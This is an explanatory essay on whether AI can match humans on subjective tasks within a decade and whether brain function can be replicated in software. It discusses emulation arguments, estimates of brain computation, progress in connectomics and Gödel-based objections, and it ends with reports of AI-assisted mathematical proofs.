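# Whether AI Will Match Humans on Subjective Tasks Within a Decade, and Whether Human Cognition Can Be Replicated in Software

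## The two claims, and what counts as a subjective task

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking. Some of this work, such as adding numbers or proving a theorem, has an answer that a machine can check, but much of it does not. People often disagree about whether a short story, a joke, a piece of advice or a hunch about which research idea deserves a year's effort is good, and its quality is largely a matter of opinion.

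Two claims about AI and subjective tasks often come together. The replicability claim is that software could replicate everything the brain does to produce judgement and creative work. The ten-year claim is that AI will match people on subjective tasks by the end of 2036. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, combined the two ideas when he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Toronto (Kalvapalle, 2025). According to The Decoder, he argued that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things, and he estimated that this would take three, five or perhaps ten years. The comparison with the brain gives some reason to think AI could match people, but no reason to expect it within ten years.

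### Algorithms, universal computers and language models

*Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) defines an algorithm as a finite list of instructions that reaches a goal in a finite time. The person or machine following the list must be able to carry out each instruction and always determine what to do next. Long division, for example, is an algorithm. A computer program expresses an algorithm in a form that a machine can run.

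In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that a single such machine, given the right instructions on its tape, could do the work of any other. Turing (1950) illustrated the idea with a wheel that turns a third of the way round every second unless somebody holds it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A short table lists which position follows which. A digital computer that holds this table can work out everything the wheel will do, and so can imitate it. Turing called digital computers universal because they can do this for any machine that moves between distinct states, however many there are. The computer needs enough memory and may need a great deal of time, but Turing wrote that, "considerations of speed apart",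 one machine can do every computing job.

Software can learn a task from examples, without anyone writing the instructions by hand. ChatGPT and its competitors run on language models, which take in text and calculate how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. The model writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. It does this calculation with a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes how developers set those strengths. In training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever it makes a mistake, so that it does better. The first and largest round, pre-training, takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples. A network trained on enough 19th-century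 Romantic poetry can recognise new poems in that style and write more of them.

Developers then refine the result. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images or a single author's prose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. An automatic test can supply the reward for a sum or a piece of code, but the reward for a poem has to come from people who say which version they prefer, or from some stand-in for them.

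A trained network is an algorithm, just as long division is, even though no one wrote its rules and no one can easily read them. The replicability claim therefore does not depend on anyone being able to explain what makes a sentence good.

### Possible, achievable, and achievable by 2036

The replicability claim is that an algorithm exists that would do what a person's brain does when they write a story or weigh an idea. Rapaport defends a cautious form of this claim, that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason" why AI should fail to match human thought. He adds that success in this sense might not come in our lifetime, "or even before the heat death of the universe".

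He uses chess as an example. A perfect way to play exists, as it does for noughts and crosses, because every possible game could in principle be written out. For chess, that would take more space and time than the universe has, so no computer will ever run the perfect algorithm. Computers still play superb chess because programmers settled for heuristics, which are algorithms that solve an easier, related problem well enough. An argument from possibility can therefore overstate both what is achievable, because the program may be impractical to run, and what is necessary, because a rougher program may be good enough.

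Whether software can match people on subjective tasks with *known methods* is a separate question. It depends on whether current kinds of training, using the text, human feedback and computing power that developers can actually obtain, would find a suitable algorithm. One can accept that such an algorithm exists and still doubt that this training would find it. In *Infinite midwit*, a 2026 essay in Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni divides intelligence into an objective kind, for problems with verifiable solutions, and a subjective kind, for problems where it is unclear whether anyone has solved them. He holds that developers can train only the objective kind. He allows that a breakthrough might prove him wrong, but says it should not be mistaken for a continuation of current trends.

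Setting a date adds further conditions, none of which are facts about brains. Even if known methods would eventually match humans on subjective tasks, whether they do so by the end of 2036 depends on how fast research moves, how much money and hardware goes into it, and whether developers choose to work on fiction or humour when code pays better. The prediction could also come true if somebody invents a better method in time.

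The ten-year claim doesn't depend on the replicability claim either. Rapaport distinguishes whether thought is *computable*, meaning that some algorithm could produce the same behaviour, from whether the brain actually *computes* it. If software wrote novels that readers liked as much as human ones, but by a process unlike a novelist's thinking, the forecast would be correct even if some part of the novelist's brain could never be simulated. A proof that the brain does something no program can do would count against the forecast only if that ability made the novels good and nothing else could replace it.

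### How people settle the quality of a piece of work

A subjective task is work whose quality only people can judge, because no answer key or automatic test exists. In *Searle on Realism vs Relativism*, the philosopher John Searle (2022) illustrated the underlying distinction by saying that Rembrandt's birth in 1606 is a matter of fact, while calling him the greatest painter who ever lived is a matter of opinion. Tasks do not divide neatly into these two kinds, so it helps to place them on a scale by how much competent judges agree.

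Mathematical proof sits at one end of the scale. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so nobody's taste affects the verdict. Taste does affect the choice of what to prove, so that task sits elsewhere on the scale. In *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, the AI researcher andreiski points out that true statements are endless and mostly dull (one plus one is two, one plus two is three), so mathematicians constantly make value judgements about which are worth proving.

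Writing a business report is a partly subjective task. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from the real work of 44 occupations, professionals ranked pieces of work from their own field without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They judged some things that can be checked, such as whether the calculations were right, but they also weighed structure, style, format and relevance, on which competent people differ.

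Agreement can be much lower on tasks that look simpler. Researchers who build language software use "subjective task" mainly for labelling, such as deciding whether a remark is funny, sarcastic, hateful or sad. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement of 27% on a well-known collection of texts labelled by emotion and 46% on one labelled for hate speech, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Carelessness does not explain all of this disagreement. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes an experiment from earlier research in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. That sounds like a question of logic, but people still disagreed in ways that were stable and individually coherent.

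Novels and poems lie towards the far end. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 star ratings from Goodreads. Differences between books accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between readers for about 30%. The readers' share largely reflects how generous each person is with ratings. The remaining two thirds combines particular readers' liking for particular books with noise. Among experienced reviewers, the book's share rose to only 7.7%. However, these were published books, and readers mostly pick books they expect to enjoy, so the figures do not show that people would struggle to tell a finished novel from a hopeless draft.

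How subjective it is to judge a poem depends on who is judging and what they are judging. For *Shaer* (2026), a system that generates Arabic poetry, three annotators scored poems from several programs against written criteria. Their agreement was 0.90 for coherence and about 0.75 for meaning, fluency and poetic quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three people following the same instructions are not representative of the reading public, but ordinary readers also agree on some things. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), people who read anonymous fragments of novels largely agreed about the strongest differences in style and about which criteria mattered, but disagreed about how literary a given phrase was.

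People can disagree in this way and still recognize that some answers to a subjective question are better than others. andreiski compares two arguments for free will. One is just an assertion that we feel our actions are up to us. The other distinguishes between being free from compulsion, which we care about, and being free from cause and effect, which we may not need. Readers who will never agree about free will can mostly agree that the second, more careful argument is better. The ten-year claim depends at least on there being such differences in quality, because without them there would be no human level for AI to reach.

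### Performance and experience

"Subjective" has a second meaning that can cause confusion here. Searle's examples are pains and itches, which exist only insofar as somebody feels them. This meaning concerns what kind of thing a pain is, not whether people agree about it. The ten-year claim concerns only the work a program produces, which readers might rate as highly as a person's even if the program feels nothing.

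The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded more in 1949, refusing to grant that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard would stop us from crediting anyone else with thought, since we cannot feel other people's feelings either. He thought we could find out how well a machine performs without first solving the mystery of consciousness, which he did not deny. Rapaport makes a similar distinction for music, holding that a computer that composes in the style of Bach does write music, whether or not the music is good.

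Mastroianni also appeals to experience. He writes that the computer "can only read the cookbook; it can't taste the meal." Even an excellent sonnet would not have been enough for Jefferson, but Mastroianni predicts that a machine without experience will not write one. Because this prediction is about performance, it bears directly on the ten-year claim, and readers can test it by judging texts without knowing who wrote them.

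### Four meanings of parity

Parity means that judges rate AI's work as highly as human work. A claim of parity must specify which humans AI is compared with, who the judges are, and the conditions. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that AI tends to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, so a single "human level" is not an adequate standard.

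Parity with an average person is often a modest standard. Most adults have never finished a short story, so a program could write one as well as they would and still be unable to do a novelist's job. Parity with a professional is closer to what employers and publishers care about. Patwardhan and colleagues used this standard, comparing AI output with work by people who had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and fourteen on average. Each task came with its full context and allowed a single attempt, whereas in an office much of the effort goes into finding out what the task is.

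Parity with the best people is much harder to reach and to demonstrate. The comparison is with a handful of novelists, comedians or scientists, whose reputations may rest on a few works and took years to settle, so a panel of volunteers reading for one evening would not establish it.

Parity with a whole population's variety has to be judged across many works. A thousand writers given the same subject will produce a thousand different stories, some of them bad. A model could beat each of those writers in a separate comparison and still write much the same story every time, and a test that looks at only one pair of stories would not reveal the repetition. Turing listed "as much diversity of behaviour as a man" among the things people said machines would never have, and a population has more diversity than one man. A model could also achieve this kind of parity and fail at others. andreiski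 describes an approach in which developers train a model to reproduce the real spread of human answers to a question, and a model that did so perfectly would reproduce the mediocre answers too.

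## The argument that software can do whatever a brain does

Sutskever made the replicability claim by comparing the brain to a digital computer. According to The Decoder, he called this comparison the "one sentence summary" of why AI will match human abilities, and concluded from it that AI could learn anything that anyone in his audience could.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about intuition in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google colleague. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan reached remarkable results without working through the intermediate steps, and felt that they were divinely inspired. Hassabis says that intuition "is not magic". He sees it as knowledge that people gain from experience but cannot put into words, and that those who are very good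 at something, such as music, hold in an efficient, abstract form. Because some process still produces it, he thinks an AI system could model it "in the limit". If he is right, the same should be true of an editor's sense that a chapter drags.

Hassabis also describes the brain as an approximate Turing machine, which could in theory learn anything computable. That is a claim about how much brains can do. The case that software can replicate human cognition depends on the converse, that a Turing machine can do whatever a brain can, and this requires a longer argument.

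### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), set the reasoning out in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which step they have to deny. He calls it the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

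In this argument, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Defeaters" are events that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a war or a ban on the research. "Before long" means within centuries.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. His claim that the brain is a machine is weaker than Sutskever's, because a machine in this sense need not be a computer or follow anything like a program. A critic who denies it has to hold that something outside physical law changes what the brain does. Believing that consciousness is non-physical is not enough, because a non-physical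 consciousness that never affected a neuron would make no difference to anyone's writing. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that it interferes with the brain in ways nobody could emulate. He does not regard the question as entirely settled.

He gives two reasons to think we will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and shows no sign of reaching a limit. The second is that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and simulating a machine's smallest processes closely enough emulates the machine. Critics have attacked this premise on mathematical, quantum and biological grounds, and others, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, deny that anyone could ever adequately model such a complex system.

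Chalmers's argument does not require the AI to be a program. If the brain exploits some exotic quantum process that no program can reproduce, he replies, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. But the replicability claim is about software, so this reply does not defend it. If a machine needed special quantum parts to write a good novel, the replicability claim would be false even though Chalmers would be right. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether computers can simulate the brain's physics.

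The last premise, that an emulated brain would be AI, is almost true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as a person does. John Searle and Ned Block have objected that a system could behave like this and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees with them, but sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. The ten-year claim can also be judged by behaviour alone.

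### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The belief that computers can simulate any physical process is called the physical Church–Turing thesis, a name that makes it sound better established than it is. The original Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Mathematicians almost universally accept it, but it only concerns calculation, so it does not imply that a computer can simulate physical processes such as storms or the activity of neurons.

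In 1985 the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch separately proposed the further idea that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes a modest version of this idea from a bold one. The modest version is that no physical computer can compute more than a Turing machine can, and the bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system to any required precision. The emulation argument relies on the bold version because it has to cover the brain whether or not the brain is a kind of computer.

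The bold version is a conjecture about what the laws of nature allow, and mathematics alone cannot settle it. Robin Gandy came closest to proving it, in 1980. He assumed that the parts of a device cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. From these assumptions he derived a set of conditions, and proved that a Turing machine can match any device that meets them. His proof does not cover devices that vary continuously, such as analogue machines.

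Copeland and colleagues argue that it does not even cover every device that satisfies Gandy's two assumptions. Their example is a pair of computers that could determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do for every program. The computers would sit in a strongly curved region of space and time, arranged so that the whole endless future of the first fits inside a single hour of the second's past. The first computer runs the program and sends a signal if it stops. If the second has received no signal after an hour, the program runs forever. Some physicists have suggested that such a pair could operate near a huge, slowly rotating black hole, but others dispute this.

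A less exotic example comes from 1981, when Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable result. Nobody knows whether the starting states they used can occur in nature. Copeland and colleagues conclude that the bold thesis is an open empirical hypothesis, and say they know of no evidence against it.

The emulation argument needs much less than the full thesis. It needs computers to be able to simulate the processes inside a brain, which could be possible even if the thesis failed near black holes. An emulation only has to run a finite brain forward, moment by moment, for as long as a person might live, so the argument doesn't need computers to answer every question about a physical system. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell, from a description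 of how a material's particles interact, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up, but their proof concerns systems of unlimited size. To block the argument at this point, a critic would need to find an uncomputable process in the brain and show that it affects what people say and do.

### Noise and finite precision

A digital computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, whereas the voltage across a neuron's membrane seems to vary smoothly, so the computer has to round. A rounding error might make one simulated neuron fire a thousandth of a second early, which might cause a second neuron to fire, and before long the simulated person could be thinking of a different word from the real person. Random disturbances in the brain would also make the two diverge, so an emulation is unlikely to track one person's thoughts for long.

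Chalmers's definition requires only approximate patterns of behaviour, and people's behaviour varies within such patterns. A novelist who slept badly will write a different page from the one she would have written after a good night's sleep. An emulation of her succeeds if its pages fall within the range of what she might have written.

Turing made this point in 1950, using an analogue calculating machine as his example. Such a machine gives slightly different answers each time. A digital computer cannot predict which answer will come next, but it can give the right sort of answer. If the computer is asked for the value of pi, it can choose at random among 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and nearby values, picking 3.14 most often. Software can imitate noise in a brain in the same way, by adding random numbers of the right size.

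Noise also weakens the worry about rounding. If random disturbances in a neuron are larger than the computer's rounding errors, the brain cannot be relying on the digits the computer drops, because the noise has already scrambled them. Matching humans on subjective tasks is also an easier standard than emulating a brain, since judges who compare two stories decide which is better, not whether a particular person would have written either.

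### How much computing a brain does

A program that needed more computing power than anyone could build would be of little use, as Rapaport's example of perfect chess shows. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith investigated whether a program that does what a brain does would have this problem. He wrote the study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimated how many floating-point operations (single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two numbers) per second would be enough.

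Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the figure. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another starts with a part whose job machines already do fairly well, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling. He gave most weight to the first method, which suggested that between 10¹³ (ten trillion) and 10¹⁷ (ten thousand times more) operations per second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He warned that the science was far from settled and that he was not a neuroscientist.

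A rough calculation shows where numbers of this size come from. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the quantities needed. A simple model treats each neuron as a leaky container that fills as pulses arrive and slowly drains. When the level reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse of its own. Updating one such neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The table adds one operation for every pulse that reaches a synapse, a simplifying assumption made here.

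| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Operations per neuron per second | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| **Operations per second for all neurons** | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Pulses per synapse per second | 0.5 | 4 |
| **Operations per second for all synapses** | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| **Total** | about 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 7 × 10¹⁵ |

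The total can be above or below Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. A more realistic neuron model tracks the channels that let charged particles through the membrane, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. With that model, simulating the neurons alone would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, near the top of his range.

Computers passed these figures some time ago. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform around 10¹⁴ operations per second, so ten of them would reach 10¹⁵. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of the range.

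Simulating the brain's biology faithfully may take far more computation than matching what the brain can do. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that a human-scale emulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range. Such estimates are rough. For a mouse brain, the summary gives 5 to 10 quadrillion operations per second, but the full survey gives about 0.1 quadrillion.

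Counting operations also leaves out storing numbers and moving them around, which Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the main hardware problem. They estimate that a human-scale emulation would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A Blackwell Ultra, a powerful AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2025, holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take about 3,500 to 10,400 of these chips just to hold the model.

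Actual attempts show how much this matters. In 2021 Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, on Japan's K computer. The machine could perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second, which by the arithmetic in the table should have been more than fast enough to keep pace with a real cerebellum, but the simulation ran 578 times slower. The simulated neurons were somewhat more complicated than the leaky container, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

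A group led by Wenlian Lu later simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a whole brain has, on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation took between one and two hours to reproduce a minute of brain activity. The researchers estimated how densely regions connect from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, each containing a great many neurons, so the model did not copy anyone's wiring. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a real scan. When they trained it to predict how people would rate the emotional effect of pictures, its predictions correlated at 0.66 with the real ratings, where 1 would be perfect. A much smaller statistical model might do as well, so this is weak evidence that the simulated neurons were doing what real ones do.

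### How far brain emulation has got

To emulate a particular brain, researchers have to record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a running model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe progress on all three, most of it in very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, from about ten individuals | reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
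| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain, male and female | predict which circuits control feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | reproduce pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | run at full scale, with inferred wiring |

The fly is the most advanced case of any size. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google with the research centre HHMI Janelia and other partners. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games and posted clips of what looked like a fly's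 brain playing them.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), examined how these clips worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find did not run the whole loop from the fly's senses to its movements. The program that played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, had learned a single track and could not play others. It also made little use of its visual input.

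A wiring map leaves out much of what a model needs. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly each synapse acts, which chemicals it uses or how it changes with learning. Researchers can work some of this out from recordings of the living brain, but as of 2025 the best recordings captured only about half of a roundworm's neurons at once and 80% of a young zebrafish's. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Hormones, the brain's supporting cells and the slow-acting chemicals that alter a neuron's behaviour may all matter, or a model may be able to approximate some of them with averages. Experts also disagree about how much of the body an emulation would need to include.

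Cost becomes a problem with larger brains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for taking the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. AI is reducing the cost of correction. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a system called PATHFINDER that made this correction 84 times faster on good images. If it did as well across a whole brain, correcting the map would cost about as much as taking the images.

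A human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's. The best map of a human brain so far covers 0.00007% of it, and its makers had fully checked only 104 of the map's roughly 16,000 cells when they released it. At present speeds, mapping the whole brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so modellers would have to study small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

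Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, by their estimate, so more money and better AI tools could speed up the work considerably. Even so, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre that took part in the survey, describes human emulation in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* as a matter of when rather than if, but "likely a few decades away". That fits comfortably within Chalmers's "before long", but not within ten years. If AI matches people on subjective tasks by the end of 2036, it will probably have done so without brain emulation.

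### Why language models do not need to copy a brain

Language models learn from people's writing rather than from a map of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI designs as fundamentally different from brain emulations, although people use the words "neuron" and "network" for both.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different brains could have written the same one. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches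 the outputs without reproducing the causes, and they expect it to fail in situations unlike those in the diary.

Inventing a plausible childhood may not be a failure on a subjective task, since novelists do it too. The more serious worry is that a model that has learned only the surface patterns of good stories might write familiar kinds well and a new kind badly. Readers could discover this without knowing how the model works. Models also learn from the writing of many people rather than one, which gives them more evidence, although no amount of finished writing records everything that happened in the writers' heads.

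The emulation argument is relevant to language models even though they don't copy brains. If a program could copy a novelist's brain, then at least one possible program can write as well as that novelist. There may be many others that work quite differently, and training is a way of searching for one. Chalmers listed machine learning and artificial evolution as alternatives to emulation. He supported them by arguing separately that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. He acknowledged that a critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

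The game of Go gives some evidence that such a search can succeed. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to check. Hassabis explains that DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and examined only those. Human players would call this sense of where to look intuition. AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, and DeepMind built it without mapping a Go player's brain.

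However, Hassabis also lists what he looks for in a problem suited to today's methods: a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to score them by. Go has all three, with winning the game as the objective. Fiction has the possibilities and the data but no agreed way to score the results. In the same conversation, he said that AI still lacked "true creativity", by which he meant the ability to come up with a deep and beautiful conjecture rather than solve a hard problem that someone else had posed. He thought asking the right question was the hardest part of science. So he could be right that AI could model intuition in the limit even if today's methods fall well short of it.

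Finding a program can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. His estimates for the brain cover only the computation needed to run the software. He repeatedly adds that one would need the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Chalmers also thought in 2010 that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware.

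If the emulation argument is sound, software that writes and judges as well as people do could exist, and on Carlsmith's central estimate it could run on computers that people can already buy. The argument does not show how anyone would find that software, how much finding it would cost or how long it would take.

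## Proposed mechanisms that software could not copy

The emulation argument fails if what people write, say or choose depends on something in the brain that no program can reproduce. Critics have proposed mathematical insight, quantum processes, living bodies and conscious experience. Some of their arguments concern what people can do, but those that concern only what people feel could be right without affecting either the replicability claim or the ten-year claim.

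*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) sorts several thinkers by their answers to two separate questions: what it would take to simulate a person's physical behaviour, and what it would take to produce awareness.

| Thinker | To simulate behaviour | To produce awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett, philosopher | computation | computation |
| David Chalmers, philosopher | computation | computation |
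| John Searle, philosopher (probably) | computation | physics beyond computation |
| Roger Penrose, mathematician and physicist | physics beyond computation | physics beyond computation |
| John Eccles, neuroscientist | more than physics | more than physics |

Only the middle column bears on the replicability claim. Searle and Dennett disagreed about consciousness for decades, but under this classification they agree that a program could reproduce what people do.

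### Mathematical insight

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of formal rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

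The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by definite rules is equivalent to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
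4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Adding the missing statement to the machine's rules makes a different machine, with a different Gödel statement. A machine with a procedure for adding such statements forever also has a Gödel statement of its own. Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether any single machine could do everything a mind does, not whether minds are superior to machines.

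The third step is the weak one. Gödel's theorem shows that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and Chalmers points out that the machine can prove this much too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if people are consistent machines, we should expect them to be unable to prove their own consistency, and Lucas gives no good reason to think they can. A program that captured a person's reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, in which case nobody could tell by inspecting it that it was consistent.

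Lucas anticipated this objection. People do contradict themselves, he wrote, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent system would be willing to assert anything. He thought we have to assume we are consistent to think at all. But assuming we are consistent is different from knowing it, and mathematicians have been confident and wrong before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for 11 years.

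The same article describes a 1962 reply by C. H. Whiteley, who proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from the rest of us.

Penrose revived the argument in two books. The second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), includes a version that does not require anyone to inspect a brain-sized program. Suppose a mathematician knows that a formal system, F, captures all her reasoning. She also knows that her reasoning is sound (it never leads to a false conclusion), so she knows that F is sound. F remains sound if the fact that she is F is added to it, and she knows this too. She can therefore see that the Gödel statement of this larger system is true. But her reasoning is now equivalent to the larger system, which cannot prove that statement. Penrose blames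 the contradiction on the assumption that a formal system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty that she is sound, which he shows is enough to produce one by itself. Take a statement, G, that amounts to "I do not believe G". The mathematician sees that if she believed G, she would be wrong. So if she is sound, she does not believe G, which makes G true. Because she is certain that she is sound, she concludes that G is true. But now she believes G, which makes G false. Nothing in this reasoning assumes that she is a machine, so a non-physical soul that was certain of its own soundness would reach the same contradiction.

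Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, goes further, arguing that a formal system can establish its own consistency. The usual formula for consistency covers every object that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic, including "non-standard" numbers that do not correspond to any proof a person could write down. Artemov gives a procedure that takes any actual proof and shows that it does not end in a contradiction, and he proves within arithmetic that the procedure always works. He says this removes the machine's supposed blind spot. His interpretation departs from the view that has been standard for nearly a century, and Lucas could reply that the machine still cannot prove the usual formula. Chalmers's objections hold whether or not Artemov is right.

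Even if some version of Lucas's argument succeeds, AI might still be able to write good novels. Lucas allowed that engineers might one day simulate "any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", but he argued that no single machine could simulate every piece.

### What AI proofs show about insight

Penrose makes a broader claim than Lucas. In a 2012 interview for the University of Oxford, he said that understanding is not a computational process and that it lets people do things computers cannot. In his view, people can see why a set of rules works and so go beyond it, while a computer follows the rules without "the faintest idea what it's doing". If he is right, computers should struggle with mathematics that requires new ideas.

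On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had verified every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

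An earlier attempt by Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is a claim about where a particular function equals zero. According to Anthropic, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie in the predicted places, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios, in *AI is changing math* (2026), that this showed AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research" and not only of solving problems people give it.

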